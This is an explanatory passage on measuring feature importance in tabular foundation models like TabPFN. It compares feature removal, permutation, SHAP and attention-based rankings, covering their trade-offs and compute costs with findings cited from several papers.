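Most models have to be retrained without a feature to remove it properly. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* that TabPFN only needs to be run again on the table without that feature, because it learns from the labelled rows it receives as input.

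Shuffling and removal can give different answers. Suppose a table contains income twice and the model averages the two columns. Shuffling one copy in the test rows corrupts half of the average, so the predictions change. If the analyst removes that copy from the whole table, the model can use the other and predict just as well. As Rundel and colleagues explain, removal therefore measures roughly whether a feature contains information that no other feature has. Shuffling comes closer to measuring whether the model uses the feature, although it creates rows in which the two incomes differ.

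Permutation importance also lets us compare very different models. *Short-Term Solar Proton Event Prediction with Energetic Electrons* (2026) compares a transformer with a method based on random forests, which has no attention weights. It rejects attention as a direct measure of what contributes to a prediction. Instead, it shuffles groups of inputs in both models, moving whole time series between samples to keep the patterns within each series intact.

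The extra runs matter more on wide tables. Biloš and colleagues measured about one second for a single TabPFN v2 prediction on a fast graphics processor. At that speed, 513 runs take about nine minutes, which is practical, but 30,001 runs take more than eight hours. Each run on such a wide table would also be slower. Rundel and colleagues save time on a related method by putting many altered test rows into one run, so that the model processes the training rows only once. This should also work for permutation importance if the analyst shuffles only test rows, but not for removal, which also changes the training rows.

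SHAP can be much slower. In *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, Sena and Azevedo (2026) needed an average of 610 seconds per dataset to explain 50 predictions with Kernel SHAP, a standard version, even on tables with few columns. They built a model that produces similar values along with its predictions in 0.06 seconds.

That model also shows why internal numbers need checking. It calculates one contribution per feature, and these add up, with a base value, to exactly the model's output score. But without training to match SHAP, the contributions agreed poorly with Kernel SHAP (an R² of 0.18, compared with 0.96 after that training). One likely reason is that each contribution comes from a token that already contains information from other columns. Attention weights in late layers have the same problem.

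Attention is most useful as a low-compute first pass over very wide tables. The widest table that López-García and colleagues used had 57,133 features, but the label token's attention weights for one row take less than a megabyte per layer. An analyst could use these weights to choose a few hundred columns to shuffle. This would miss any feature that the model uses but barely attends to, so the analyst should also shuffle the remaining columns as a group.

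Some evidence suggests that such a ranking is reasonable. *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues, 2021) compared average attention in a tabular transformer with permutation importance. Attention matched the permutation ranking about as well as integrated gradients did and took much less computation. In tests with up to 30,000 columns, López-García and colleagues found that their attention scores recovered planted features about as well as those of Kolberg and colleagues' model.

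Attention measures can also help locate where in the network a model selects its information, which shuffling inputs can't do. In TabPFN v2, for example, sharp row attention in the tenth block led Biloš and colleagues to the place where their intervention ruined the predictions. The accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the network's internal vectors also jumps there, from 47% after the ninth block to 78% after the tenth.

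If shuffling an informative column changes nothing, the model isn't using it, and the same approach could help explain why. Low attention to the column in every layer would suggest that the model never picked it out. High attention in a middle layer would suggest that the model picked it out but failed to use its contents, so the analyst could look for the fault in later layers.
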